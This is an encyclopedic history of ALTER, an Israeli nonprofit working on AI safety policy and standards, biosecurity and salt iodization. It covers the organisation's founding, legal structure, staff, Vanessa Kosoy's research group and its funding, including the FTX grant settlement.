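# ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience: founding, structure and history

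## What ALTER was founded to do, and how it began

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small Israeli nonprofit that does research and policy work on threats to humanity as a whole, mainly from artificial intelligence and disease. David Manheim, a public policy researcher, began setting it up in 2021, and it became a legal entity in March 2022. By 2026 it worked mostly on AI policy, especially drafting international technical standards. Most of the public record on ALTER comes from its own updates, which it posts about twice a year on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion website.

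ALTER grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good for others. In December 2022, eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX's implosion is costing Israel's effective altruism movement* defined it more narrowly, as a philosophy that donors should use their giving to do "the greatest good for the greatest number of people", but effective altruists also apply this aim to careers and research.

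Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists hold it, usually because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The second case includes futures where people survive but can never recover, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. People can want to prevent either without being longtermists, which matters for how people at ALTER understood their own label.

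### Manheim before ALTER

Manheim came to these subjects through public policy. RePEc's *David Manheim*, an entry in an index of economics research, lists his 2017 doctorate from the graduate school of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In those years he worked on subjects including infectious disease, flood insurance, counter-terrorism finance and virtual currencies, according to Foresight Institute's *2021 Fellow David Manheim*. By 2021 he was a postdoctoral researcher studying global catastrophic risks and the lessons of COVID-19.

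An earlier contract most closely resembles ALTER's later work in biology. Open Philanthropy paid David Manheim $65,308 to find out how experts judge the chance that disease could end humanity (*David Manheim — Research on Existential Risk from Infectious Disease*). He was to review the literature on the major biological risks, draw up a protocol for interviewing experts at bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control, and analyse their answers. Open Philanthropy said it funded the work to get rigorous estimates of these risks and to bring early-career people into a field it thought neglected.

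Manheim's work on AI includes "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", written with Scott Garrabrant and listed on RePEc. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. It worries researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, because a trained system pursues the measure its designers chose rather than the thing they wanted. Manheim was also one of the Good Judgment Project's original superforecasters, volunteers with unusually good records of predicting world events. The project won a forecasting competition run for the American intelligence agencies, according to Foresight Institute's *David Manheim*.

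David Manheim's visiting researcher page at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, also lists 1Day Sooner, which campaigns on behalf of volunteers for trials that deliberately infect people to test vaccines. He had also done research at the Council on Strategic Risks, the World Bank and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of existential risk.

In late 2021 Manheim was planning to work with the Oxford institute, but it could not pay him. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker for longtermist projects, offered to cover his salary at ALTER instead. So in its first months ALTER served partly to keep one researcher in work he was already doing. Oliver Habryka, who handled the application, wrote that he had not evaluated it in great depth because the institute would gladly have paid Manheim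 if it could. The grant is therefore good evidence that people in the field trusted Manheim, but only weak evidence that anyone had examined the plan for an Israeli organisation.

### From a grant application to a registered association

Sources date ALTER to 2021 or to 2022, and both dates are defensible. The earliest record is of a small grant to Manheim from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) write in *May-August 2021* that the grant was for "setting up a new longtermist organization in Israel" and was limited to costs such as legal fees and accounting. Their report covers applications received before 3 August 2021, so Manheim had a plan by that summer.

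The organisation had its name by the following winter. On 3 February 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten published a notice for an academic research and advocacy organisation "being started in Israel", among pitches from people seeking money or collaborators. The quoted wording comes from *ALTER*, a page in a machine-made archive of the blog. The organisation incorporated in March, according to eJewishPhilanthropy, whose reporter interviewed Manheim.

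On 19 April 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher and a member of ALTER's board, advertised a research position in ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. This agenda is Kosoy's programme to build a mathematical theory of AI agents from which safety guarantees could be proved. She called ALTER a new charity. Astral Codex Ten shared the vacancy five days later.

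Manheim made the general announcement on the EA Forum on 12 June 2022. He described ALTER as an organisation he "started founding last year" and said it was now "launched and funded". He confirmed that it had incorporated as an amutah, an Israeli registered nonprofit association, but said he and his first employee were still working through a "byzantine mess of regulations" before it could properly function.

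The project began in 2021, but the association dates from 2022. March 2022 is the better single founding date because it marks a legal act. Habryka's note on the grant of late 2021 already refers to the organisation Manheim "has set up", but Bergal and colleagues were writing retrospectively in 2022.

EA Israel, the national effective altruism organisation, dates from 2020 and was involved with ALTER from early on. eJewishPhilanthropy calls ALTER a spin-off of EA Israel and one of two organisations that it had incubated. "Incubated" is more accurate, because a spin-off usually begins as part of its parent and nothing in the early documents shows that ALTER did. ALTER had its own founder and its own subject, though it shared people, premises and a movement with EA Israel. The start-up money went to Manheim from international funds, and his announcement mentions EA Israel mainly as an organisation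 that would share ALTER's office. EA Israel (2023), reviewing its own work in 2022, counted six organisations that the Israeli EA community had launched in two years, and described its own contribution to ALTER as organisational support.

ALTER and EA Israel differed most in their subject matter. EA Israel describes its mission as supporting a community that is "trying to do the maximum good in the world". In practice it taught courses, advised people on careers, and worked to make Israeli donations more effective, none of which was particularly about catastrophes.

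### How ALTER has described its aim

The fullest statement of ALTER's purpose is in the June 2022 announcement. Manheim wrote that ALTER would give Israel "an academic and policy focus" on averting global catastrophes and threats to humanity's survival, and on making the long-term future better. ALTER's job was to create a field of research that Israel lacked.

The statement covers every sort of catastrophe, but nearly all the projects under it were about AI. Manheim planned a conference to introduce AI safety to Israeli academics and graduate students, followed by programming and grants to draw some of them in, and he was hiring the mathematician for Kosoy's agenda. He mentioned policy work without giving a topic, and he did not mention biology, the field in which he had the most experience, by name.

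Within weeks, a shorter description appeared in *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, EA Forum's reference page on the organisation, which describes ALTER as "focused on improving the short- and long-term future". The page also calls ALTER an academic research and advocacy organisation, the exact phrase used in the February notice. "Advocacy" is blunter than "policy focus", and "short-" is new. The addition probably predates the November 2022 fraud at the cryptocurrency firm FTX, which damaged effective altruism's reputation, so it is unlikely to be a retreat from longtermism in response. In the revisions that EA Forum preserves, the sentence already appears beside the earliest funding figure, which the editors gave as of July 2022. Manheim himself edited the page on 27 May 2024, according to EA Forum, and the wording stayed. The description is loose, since almost any charity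 hopes to improve the short-term future.

In January 2023 ALTER opened its end-of-year update by calling itself an organisation that "works on several EA priority areas and causes", and ALTER (2023) repeated the sentence in June. This is ALTER's broadest description of itself. It no longer mentions risk or the future, and defines the work by the priorities of the effective altruism (EA) movement. The June projects required a description this broad, since they ranged from AI safety and the Biological Weapons Convention to the iodine in Israeli table salt. The wording is probably also partly due to the audience, because EA Forum readers know which causes the movement ranks highly, while a member of the Israeli public would have learned little from it.

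ALTER's later descriptions of its work were narrower. Its May 2024 update began with its efforts to encourage people in Israel who wanted to work on AI safety and to pursue AI policy abroad, and described salt iodization as "on the side" of its main work. By the end of that year, ALTER called AI policy and standards its "primary focus recently". It also described its policy focus as "almost exclusively international" and said only its talent development was aimed mainly at Israel.

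ALTER made that last remark in reply to a grantor who had just told it that Israel was not a priority country, so it had a motive to stress its foreign work. But the rest of the update supports the remark. Manheim was contributing to an American government consortium on AI safety, to the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and to an International Organization for Standardization standard on human oversight, while ALTER thought Israeli regulation was unlikely to have much direct effect. ALTER launched a new website at the same time, partly to show its current focus areas better.

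New grants may have reinforced ALTER's shift to AI policy, but they did not start it, because ALTER had named AI policy as its main concern before receiving them. ALTER (2025) reported that the grants could pay only for AI policy, leaving contract income to support work in other areas.

ALTER kept the same order of priorities in its 2026 statement. It wrote that AI policy and standards "remain ALTER's primary focus", with less work on biosecurity, the risks where AI meets biology (AIxBio), the philosophy of AI and public health.

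Compared with the June 2022 sentence, this shows that Israel's role changed more than AI's. AI dominates both the first list of projects and the latest. But in 2022 most of the AI work was finding and supporting researchers, especially Israeli ones, while in 2026 most of it was helping to write rules that governments and companies anywhere might use. Israel became mostly ALTER's base, though in 2026 ALTER was still about to announce the winner of a prize for AI safety research done there. ALTER has combined academic research with policy since the February 2022 notice.

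Manheim's 2022 sentence stated a purpose, while ALTER's 2026 sentence reported how it had spent its time. An organisation can spend most of a year on standards for human oversight because it thinks they reduce catastrophic risk, so a change in ALTER's work need not mean a change in its purpose. ALTER's own reasoning supports that reading. In its work on a standard for generative AI, for example, it pressed for loss of control and bioterrorism to be included in the risks that organisations must consider.

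### What "longtermist" meant

Both 2021 grant descriptions use the word "longtermist". So does Kosoy's April 2022 advertisement, which called ALTER a charity "for promoting longtermist causes", though Kosoy was uneasy enough about the word to add a footnote to it. Manheim's June 2022 statement of purpose and ALTER's 2023 descriptions of itself don't use the word.

She wrote there that she did not think the long-term future should override every other concern, and that existential risk from AI "can plausibly materialize in my own lifetime". She therefore took a longtermist cause to be one that is "important even if you only care about the long-term future", not one that matters to nobody else.

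On Kosoy's wording, longtermist work has to be important to someone who cares only about the far future, but it may matter just as much to people who don't share that view. If the work were important *only if* one cares about the far future, a person who gives the far future no special weight could ignore ALTER. If Kosoy is right about the timing, a parent who wants her children to reach old age has reason enough to worry about AI. When a reader asked how long the job would last, the answer was "Until we either solve AI alignment or the AI apocalypse comes", with a smiley.

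Kosoy was speaking for herself, and her interpretation never became an official definition. It is still consistent with longtermism in the sense that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. She rejected the stronger doctrine that the far future outweighs everything else.

Her test sorts ALTER's projects fairly well. Work on AI passes, and so does work against pandemics severe enough to threaten civilisation. Salt iodization is harder to classify, because it would protect the brain development of children born in Israel now, and someone who cared only about the distant future would have little reason to make it a high priority. ALTER itself placed the project outside its highest-priority areas, and defended it as valuable in its own right and as a way to meet lawmakers it could not otherwise reach. The EA Forum's phrase "short- and long-term future" describes that part of the work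 more accurately.

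## Legal form, people, and the research group that separated

An amutah is the usual legal form for an Israeli charity. Under Israel's Associations Law of 1980, two or more people can found one for any lawful purpose, provided they do not intend to distribute profits to its members. Once the Registrar of Associations, a Justice Ministry official, registers it, the amutah legally exists and can employ people, sign contracts and hold money in its own name.

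Nobody owns an amutah. Its members elect a board and approve the accounts at a general meeting. Members are the people with a vote, who may be far fewer than the organisation's supporters. The board runs the organisation, and a separate audit committee or outside auditor checks on the board. Every year the amutah must send the Registrar a financial report, and an accountant must audit the reports of larger ones. So although Manheim founded ALTER and directs it, he legally answers to its board.

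ALTER's Hebrew name is הארגון למען קיימות ארוכת טווח וחוסן (אלתר), literally "the Organisation for Long-Term Sustainability and Resilience". The name appears in a list of grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which organises grant recommendations, chiefly for the donor Jaan Tallinn. ALTER is listed as its own receiving charity, whereas several other projects, such as the prediction site Manifold Markets, had to receive their money through another charity. The practical benefit of completing the Israeli paperwork was that ALTER could receive grants directly. Its mathematical research later received money through another charity.

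### Staff, fellows and board

Manheim has led ALTER from the start. Kosoy called him its director in her April 2022 hiring notice, and he has the same title on the page for the Technion's *AI Safety Israel Conference* (2022), which he helped organise. In January 2023 ALTER announced that he would work that year as "full time director of research and policy". He also kept responsibility for direction and planning. ALTER (2026) reported that he had spent a large portion of his time on secondment to a joint project on standards for evaluating AI.

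By June 2022 ALTER had also hired Naham Shapiro as operations manager, to do much of the day-to-day work from EA Israel's office. The staff was apparently small enough that he wrote about policy too. Three years later ALTER reported that he had published an article in an Israeli journal on catastrophic risks to the food supply.

Most of the other people who have worked under ALTER's name were fellows, who each worked on their own subject for a limited time. Ram Rachum was the first fellow ALTER funded to work on AI safety. ALTER met him through its 2022 conference, and he studied how multiple AI agents cooperate and deceive each other. By December 2023 he had finished his fellowship and was looking for money to continue as an affiliate. Rona Tobolsky, a policy fellow in 2023, began a master's degree in disaster preparedness at Tel Aviv University that year. In May 2024 ALTER announced that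 Asher Brass would be its standards fellow alongside his work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The title "fellow" is therefore a poor guide to who paid someone, since ALTER funded Rachum's research but Brass already had a post elsewhere.

The fellowships also showed how little research ALTER could supervise by itself. Some machine learning research makes AI systems both safer and more capable, so a charity worried about AI might speed up the development it wants to make safer. Manheim screened the fellows' plans for this risk, but ALTER admitted in June 2023 that he had "limited ability to make determinations", especially where the risk was not obvious. ALTER asked researchers at other organisations for informal advice and matched fellows with outside mentors. It called the shortage of such help a bottleneck.

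In December 2023 ALTER listed eight board members: Vanessa Kosoy, Joshua Fox, Edo Arad, Gidi Kadosh, Daniel Aronovich, Ezra Hausdorff, and Yonatan Cale and Shahar Avin, who had just joined. Arad and Kadosh had both helped to run EA Israel, but two of the eight seats did not give EA Israel's organisers control of ALTER. Some board members also did practical work. Fox and Kosoy, for example, had corrected the translation of ALTER's first website.

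Manheim was not one of the eight, which fits the usual separation between a charity's paid director and the board that oversees him. ALTER has announced no further changes to the board in its half-yearly updates since then.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's research is the hardest part of ALTER's work to assign to an organisation. Her mathematical theory is about agents, systems that learn about their surroundings and act to achieve goals. *Agent Foundations*, a page from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, describes them as "computationally bounded (approximately) rational agents". They have too little time and memory to consider every possibility, but they choose nearly as well as those limits allow. Kosoy's main tool is computational learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs to reach a given standard. A typical result is a regret bound, a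 proven limit on how much less reward an agent earns than the best available strategy would have earned. Engineers can test an AI system in many situations and still be unable to prove how it will behave in a new one. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that any safety proofs would rest on clearly stated assumptions.

Four roles matter in deciding whose research this was. The employer pays the researcher. The contract holder signs the agreement with the funder and is responsible for the money. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The research lead decides what the researchers work on. ALTER, the US charity Ashgro, and Kosoy's own group CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory) have divided these roles differently over time.

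| Period | Researchers | Employer | Holder of the grant or contract | Research lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Vadim Weinstein | ALTER | ALTER | Kosoy, as a board member |
| From late 2023 | Gergely Szucs, later also Alex Appel | The US project, legally part of Ashgro | Ashgro, as fiscal sponsor | Kosoy |
| UK government contract, from 2024 | Kosoy and the US team | ALTER for Kosoy, the US project for the team | Ashgro | Kosoy |
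| From mid-2025 | Kosoy and Appel | ALTER for Kosoy, CORAL for Appel | CORAL, through a fiscal sponsor | Kosoy |

### The first mathematician and the prize

At first the research clearly belonged to ALTER. In April 2022 Kosoy sought a mathematician, offering a salary of $60,000 to $180,000 a year, depending on the candidate's record, and the freedom to work from almost anywhere. A regrant from the FTX Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, was to fund the post. The researcher could choose any open problem in the agenda, or a new one that Kosoy thought important enough, and would have to get results "with minimal or no guidance". By June a mathematician had accepted the offer, and in January 2023 ALTER named the recruit as Vadim Weinstein.

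By June 2023 ALTER was describing its first hire for the agenda as "not as successful as hoped". It concluded that Kosoy should give future researchers more guidance and time, and that it should hire people only once it understood what they concretely planned to do. Both lessons reverse the terms of the 2022 advertisement, so ALTER was blaming the design of the job at least as much as the person in it. It also wanted a research manager but had no money for one. FTX had collapsed within about two months of Weinstein's expected start, and ALTER had to look for another way to pay him. ALTER did not give this as a reason for the disappointment, but it can't have made a new, loosely supervised job easier.

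Kosoy had meanwhile also tried to find researchers by offering a prize. In September 2022 she announced $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Entrants could submit a paper or a post on the discussion site LessWrong, but it had to contain a real mathematical advance. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and she and three other judges would each give every finalist between 0 and 4 points, for a maximum of 16. Kosoy, in *[Closed] Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, named the other judges as Adam Shimi, Alexander Appel and Daniel Filan. ALTER would not award the main prize unless a finalist scored at least 12 points.

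Kosoy wrote that her "foremost reason" for organising the prize was to hire researchers to continue the agenda. She promised contestants no mentoring, because she wanted to identify people who could work without much guidance. Nine months later ALTER decided that its first hire had needed more guidance, which weakens the case for that design. A contest can show that someone can produce a good result alone, but not that they will keep doing so in a job with little supervision.

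Kosoy promised to announce any winner publicly. ALTER has reported no award in its half-yearly updates from December 2023 onwards. In 2025, ALTER launched a separate annual prize for AI safety research in Israel with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence.

### A project in the United States

In December 2023 ALTER reported that a "new, independent program" in the United States, rather than ALTER itself, had hired the next researcher, Gergely Szucs, and would fund learning-theoretic work outside Israel. ALTER supported the programme, and Ashgro was its fiscal sponsor.

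"Independent" here means independent of ALTER, because a project under Ashgro is not a separate legal entity. Ashgro's *FAQs* explain that it usually offers comprehensive sponsorship, in which the project legally becomes part of Ashgro and Ashgro hires the project's leader. Ashgro handles the accounts, legal work and taxes, typically for 5% to 10% of the project's income, and the project can take money from foundations that give only to registered US charities. Ashgro recommends the arrangement for AI safety projects that are temporary or too small to run a charity, so it suited a project with one mathematician.

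The people in charge were the same as before. An undated donation page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, lists Kosoy as manager and adviser of the research, Szucs and Alex Appel as employees, and Manheim as responsible for operations and management. Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, had been a judge for Kosoy's prize. The project had hired him by May 2024.

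Much of the team's work concerned infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy and Appel had developed for agents that cannot describe their world completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, which are full descriptions of how the world might behave. Bayesian guarantees usually require one of these hypotheses to be true, which is unlikely because the real world is far more complicated than any agent inside it. The problem is worse when several agents interact, since each would need an accurate model of others that are also modelling it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent chooses the strategy that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows. Szucs applied these ideas to quantum physics and planned to work on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents.

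ALTER was not consistent about whether the US project was part of it. In a May 2024 update, ALTER wrote of "our US-based work" on the agenda and called the project "ALTER-US, our sister-project", but also said the work was being split off more fully because "it is not part of ALTER". Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*, an entry in a database of American charities, lists "alter" among Ashgro's programmes. The entry almost certainly refers to the US project, but because the names are so similar, a reader could easily take it to mean that Ashgro sponsored the Israeli association.

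ALTER's denial is right on the legal facts, because Szucs and Appel worked for an American project whose money Ashgro managed. The word "our" is still understandable, since ALTER's director ran the project's operations and an ALTER board member led the project's research.

### The ARIA contract

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, awarded the research money from a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's aim as using AI agents to model critical systems and verify that they are safe. Kosoy's project was in a group developing the underlying theory. The group was to devise precise languages for describing a system's surroundings and what it would mean for the system to be safe, so that a computer could check proofs about the system.

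ARIA lists the project as "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" and names Vanessa Kosoy as its researcher and ALTER as its institution, without mentioning Ashgro. But ALTER said in December 2024 that Ashgro held the contract with ARIA and had engaged ALTER as a subcontractor. ALTER said it employed Kosoy and supplied a small amount of Manheim's time for management. It described Kosoy as the principal investigator and said she also managed the team in the United States.

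ALTER's account is the better guide to the contract because ALTER was a party to the arrangement and described each organisation's part in it, while ARIA was publishing a list of researchers and their affiliations. The two accounts are compatible, since ALTER was Kosoy's employer. The arrangement was odd in that ALTER worked under a contract held by the sponsor of the team Kosoy managed, so she directed colleagues who did not work for ALTER.

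The contract also changed Kosoy's position within ALTER. MATS had described her as a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, and an "Executive Board Member" of ALTER. She was still on the board in December 2023, and a year later she was on the payroll.

ALTER's updates do not record whether Kosoy left the board when she took the job. Her LessWrong profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, describes her as ALTER's director of AI research and mentions no board seat. That makes it somewhat more likely that she stepped down, although people often leave things out of short profiles. Israel restricts what an amutah can pay its board members, so that those who supervise the spending do not profit from it. Kosoy may therefore have had to resign before ALTER could employ her, but her change of title does not establish that she did.

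### CORAL

In July 2025 ALTER announced that its work with Kosoy and her team was "now a separate organization", which it would still support administratively to some extent. Szucs had decided to leave to pursue interests outside mathematics and AI alignment. That left Kosoy and Appel, whom Kosoy names as the whole team in an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. The appeal was for money to hire a third researcher, and it raised none.

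CORAL seems to be the US project under a new name. The donation page for the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project* has the same web address and the same description of the project's purpose as the LTER page had, and CORAL is still listed there as a fiscally sponsored project. CORAL could therefore be a separate organisation in the everyday sense, with its own name, leader and budget, without being a separate legal entity. The sponsor, Ashgro, has apparently changed its name too, since Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, now lists its tax number under the name Sangro Inc.

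The separation was still incomplete in 2026. ALTER called CORAL's work "substantively separate" that year, but Kosoy's salary still passed through ALTER. Her profile lists her as research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, with an ALTER email address. She is a doctoral student at the Technion, and she describes her doctoral research and her "CORAL/ALTER research" as "one and the same".

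This makes it hard to credit the results to a single institution. In the update that announced the separation, ALTER reported a paper that Appel had presented at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. Appel was never ALTER's employee, so the paper is better counted as CORAL's. The same applies to the work of the students Kosoy mentored through MATS, which ALTER had mentioned in 2024. Kosoy wrote some of her own papers while she was an ALTER employee, but ALTER did not direct that research. By the end of 2025, ALTER (2025) had largely stopped reporting the group's results as its own news, giving the research one line and referring readers to CORAL for details.

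## Who has paid for ALTER

Kosoy's salary passes through ALTER's accounts, but ALTER can't spend that money on anything else. Much of its other income has also been restricted, so the total of the grants on funders' lists is a poor guide to what ALTER could afford to do in any one year.

General support is a grant a charity may spend on any of its work, including rent and salaries. A restricted grant pays only for an agreed purpose. Contract income is payment for work a client wants done, and the charity can spend any surplus as it likes. ALTER has also held money it could not use, and for several months it could not collect grants funders had already awarded.

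### Start-up money in 2021

ALTER began with $75,000 from two funds belonging to Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations and has specialists choose the grants. Daniel and colleagues list $5,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund for legal and accounting costs, and say Manheim was looking elsewhere for an operating budget. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) lists $70,000 for six months of Manheim's salary and for setting up the organisation. Part of the $70,000 was for research he was already doing, but ALTER said in June 2022 that the money had gone to the organisation.

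The EA Forum's page on ALTER gives a total of "over $150,000" from Effective Altruism Funds, about twice as much. The difference is an $80,000 grant, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), which paid Manheim to study the structure of risks from AI. The fund described the grant purely as research and did not mention a new organisation, so the money was not ALTER's. Neither was Open Philanthropy's earlier payment for his research on infectious disease.

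### Two large funders in 2022

By June 2022 ALTER expected to have enough money to last through 2024, thanks to two much larger funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists a grant of $400,000 for general support, paid by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. ALTER planned to use it for future conferences and as a reserve to expand when it found something especially promising.

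SFF's unusual way of choosing grants helps to explain ALTER's later mixed results with it. SFF asks a small group of evaluators, called Recommenders, to estimate how much good each additional sum of money would do at each applicant. An algorithm then lets the Recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever they value most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the donor decides how much to defer to each of them. SFF says the system favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

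ALTER's other large funder was the FTX Future Fund. Its main grant was to cover most of ALTER's operations, policy work and conferences for 18 months, as well as some grants that ALTER would make to others. The regrant for Kosoy's mathematician was separate. It came from a programme that gave independent grantmakers budgets to spend at their own discretion (leopold and Beckstead, 2022, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). EA Forum lists $320,000 from the Future Fund but does not specify whether this includes the regrant, and ALTER's updates give no figure for either payment.

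### The FTX collapse

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with some $8 billion missing. ALTER still had much of the main grant in its account. Under American law, a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it gave away before it failed, so ALTER might have had to repay the grant. In December, Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he assumed ALTER would have to repay it and was already treating the money as lost. He said he was "not willing to use money" that could otherwise compensate the people FTX had defrauded.

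ALTER put the money in a separate account while it tried to find out what the law required. Its bank reacted to the FTX grant by barring ALTER from receiving money from international organisations, and nearly all of ALTER's funders were abroad. In January 2023, ALTER was not spending the FTX money and could not collect other grants. It did not name those grants, but SFF's $400,000 was probably among them. ALTER said EA Israel might be able to lend it money in the meantime.

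ALTER now expected its money to run out at the end of 2023, a year earlier than planned, even if the other grants arrived. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he wasn't worried about ALTER's survival, but that it had stopped many things it was doing or planning because it could no longer pay for them.

The banking trouble was "largely resolved" by June 2023, according to ALTER. It had also received a promise of money from an EA donor lottery to replace the regrant. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all the money goes. ALTER probably never held this money. In December 2023 it reported that the project sponsored by Ashgro was managing the "earlier funding" for another researcher on Kosoy's agenda.

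In the same update ALTER announced a settlement with the FTX Debtors, the group of bankrupt FTX companies. ALTER could return all of the initial grant except roughly a third, which it had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. If that grant was $320,000, ALTER returned about $213,000 and used about $107,000. ALTER did not say how much of that third it had spent and how much it had only committed, so it may have made some payments after the bankruptcy to people it had already agreed to pay. Such payments would be hard to reconcile with Manheim's refusal to use the money, although breaking the agreements would have passed FTX's losses on to those people.

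### Was the FTX grant for salt?

eJewishPhilanthropy gave a different account of the grant's purpose. It reported that the FTX Foundation, of which the Future Fund was part, had given ALTER about NIS 1 million, or $288,000, to help find ways of getting more iodized salt to Israelis.

The two amounts are easier to reconcile than the two purposes. The newspaper's conversion implies a rate of about 3.47 shekels to the dollar, but the rate in the spring of 2022 was only about 3.2 or 3.3. At that rate, $320,000 was worth slightly more than NIS 1 million, so the two figures probably describe the same payment.

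ALTER's account of the grant's purpose is more credible. ALTER described the grant in June 2022, months before the collapse gave it any reason to present the money in a particular way, and did not list salt among its plans. The newspaper also reported that the donation was about as large as ALTER's annual budget, and ALTER is unlikely to have planned to spend that much on salt while running a conference on AI safety and hiring staff.

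eJewishPhilanthropy seems to have presented the salt campaign, one possible use of the grant, as the purpose of the whole grant. It was partly right, because the grant covered policy work and the campaign was policy work. By January 2023 ALTER was listing the campaign among its plans. The article opened with salt, which was also the project its readers would most easily recognise.

### The award of 2023

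At the end of 2023, ALTER reported an award of $339,900, nearly as large as SFF's 2022 grant but much less useful for running the organisation. ALTER described it as two overlapping grants. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme that ran alongside SFF's round, gave $316,900 for mathematical alignment research. SFF gave $23,000, first for general expenses and then for learning theory.

In its table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives the same total, $339,900, but lists all of it under Lightspeed rather than SFF itself, in instalments of $316,900 and $23,000. Lightspeed's evaluators decided their amounts first, and SFF's evaluators then considered those amounts when deciding whether an applicant needed more. That procedure fits ALTER's description of the $23,000 as an addition to the Lightspeed grant. Tallinn was the donor in either case, so the two accounts differ mainly in which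 programme they credit.

The difference in stated purpose matters more. SFF's table lists the whole award as "General Support", but ALTER said the Lightspeed money was only for learning theory. ALTER is probably right, since looser terms would have benefited it. SFF uses the same label for nearly every organisation whose purpose it gives, so the label is weak evidence that ALTER could spend the money freely. ALTER was also considering asking for some of the Lightspeed grant to go to the US project, so it may not have kept the full amount.

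In December 2023, ALTER had enough cash coming in to pay for its core operations until the end of 2024, but had not settled how much of it could be used for them. Five months later, ALTER (2024) confirmed that the award had left its core work short of money for the year.

### Contracts, and why they could pay for lobbying

Contracts filled much of the gap. In 2024 Manheim began consulting for RAND as part of his job at ALTER, mostly on biological risks and AIxBio. ALTER said the contract had "greatly improved" its finances. It also earned contract income from the ARIA research programme, through the subcontract from Ashgro. ALTER expected these two sources to provide almost all its income in 2025. It had not secured income beyond October 2025 and described its reserves as minimal.

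ALTER has not published the value of either contract. It probably had less freedom in spending the ARIA money than the RAND money, because it had to pay Kosoy's salary out of the ARIA money.

ALTER had sought contract income partly to hire a political lobbyist for the salt campaign. The lobbyist was inexpensive, but ALTER said grant restrictions made the work difficult to fund. In July 2025 it went further, writing that nonprofit grants cannot pay for lobbying at all.

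That describes ALTER's position fairly well, though it is too broad as a general rule. American law penalises a private foundation that gives money specifically for lobbying. When such a foundation supports a foreign organisation, it often has to make the recipient promise not to lobby with the grant. Many other funders set similar conditions to avoid legal trouble. A client such as RAND, by contrast, is buying research. To take invented figures, if RAND paid ALTER $10,000 for work that cost $8,000, it would have no claim on the remaining $2,000, and ALTER could spend that on a lobbyist. But ALTER had to give up some of Manheim's time to earn this money.

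### SFF's refusal in 2024

ALTER had hoped that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would provide the rest of its 2025 budget and a reserve. It received a small speculation grant, then nothing in the main round. Speculation grants are an early portion of funding that individual grantors can approve quickly, up to $200,000 each under the rules in the *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*.

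ALTER's account is consistent with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which does not list ALTER among the recommended organisations. SFF told ALTER that applicants had asked for more money than the round could provide. SFF still expected to distribute $19.86 million, well above the $5 million to $15 million it had estimated.

ALTER also reported comments from two grantors, including one that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER called this a slight misapprehension because its policy work was almost all international. But the same update covered parliamentary meetings in Jerusalem, the salt bill and efforts to bring Israel into the Biological Weapons Convention, so an evaluator could easily have got the impression that ALTER's work focused on Israel.

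The other grantor had said that generalist organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate. ALTER replied only that this "seems unfortunate". The grantor had a point. SFF's recommenders have to estimate what an extra sum would achieve, and with general support they can't know which project will get it. An evaluator who valued AI standards highly and salt very little would have to guess how ALTER would divide the money. A grant restricted to one subject avoids this problem, and ALTER got grants of that kind in 2025.

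### AI policy grants from 2025

In July 2025 ALTER announced support from Open Philanthropy and two Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) speculation grantors, all of it for AI policy, but gave no amounts. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $82,000 for ALTER, made up of $60,000 in speculation grants and a $22,000 matching pledge. SFF again labels the money general support. SFF separately recommended $140,000 for CORAL, which was not income for ALTER.

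A matching pledge pays out only when other donors give. If the rate were one to one, ALTER would have to raise $22,000 elsewhere to claim all of it. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 so that its grantees would rely less on a single source. Its algorithm gave a better score to applicants who accepted them. At the end of 2025, ALTER was still looking for donations to match, although it had enough money for its basic work through most of 2026.

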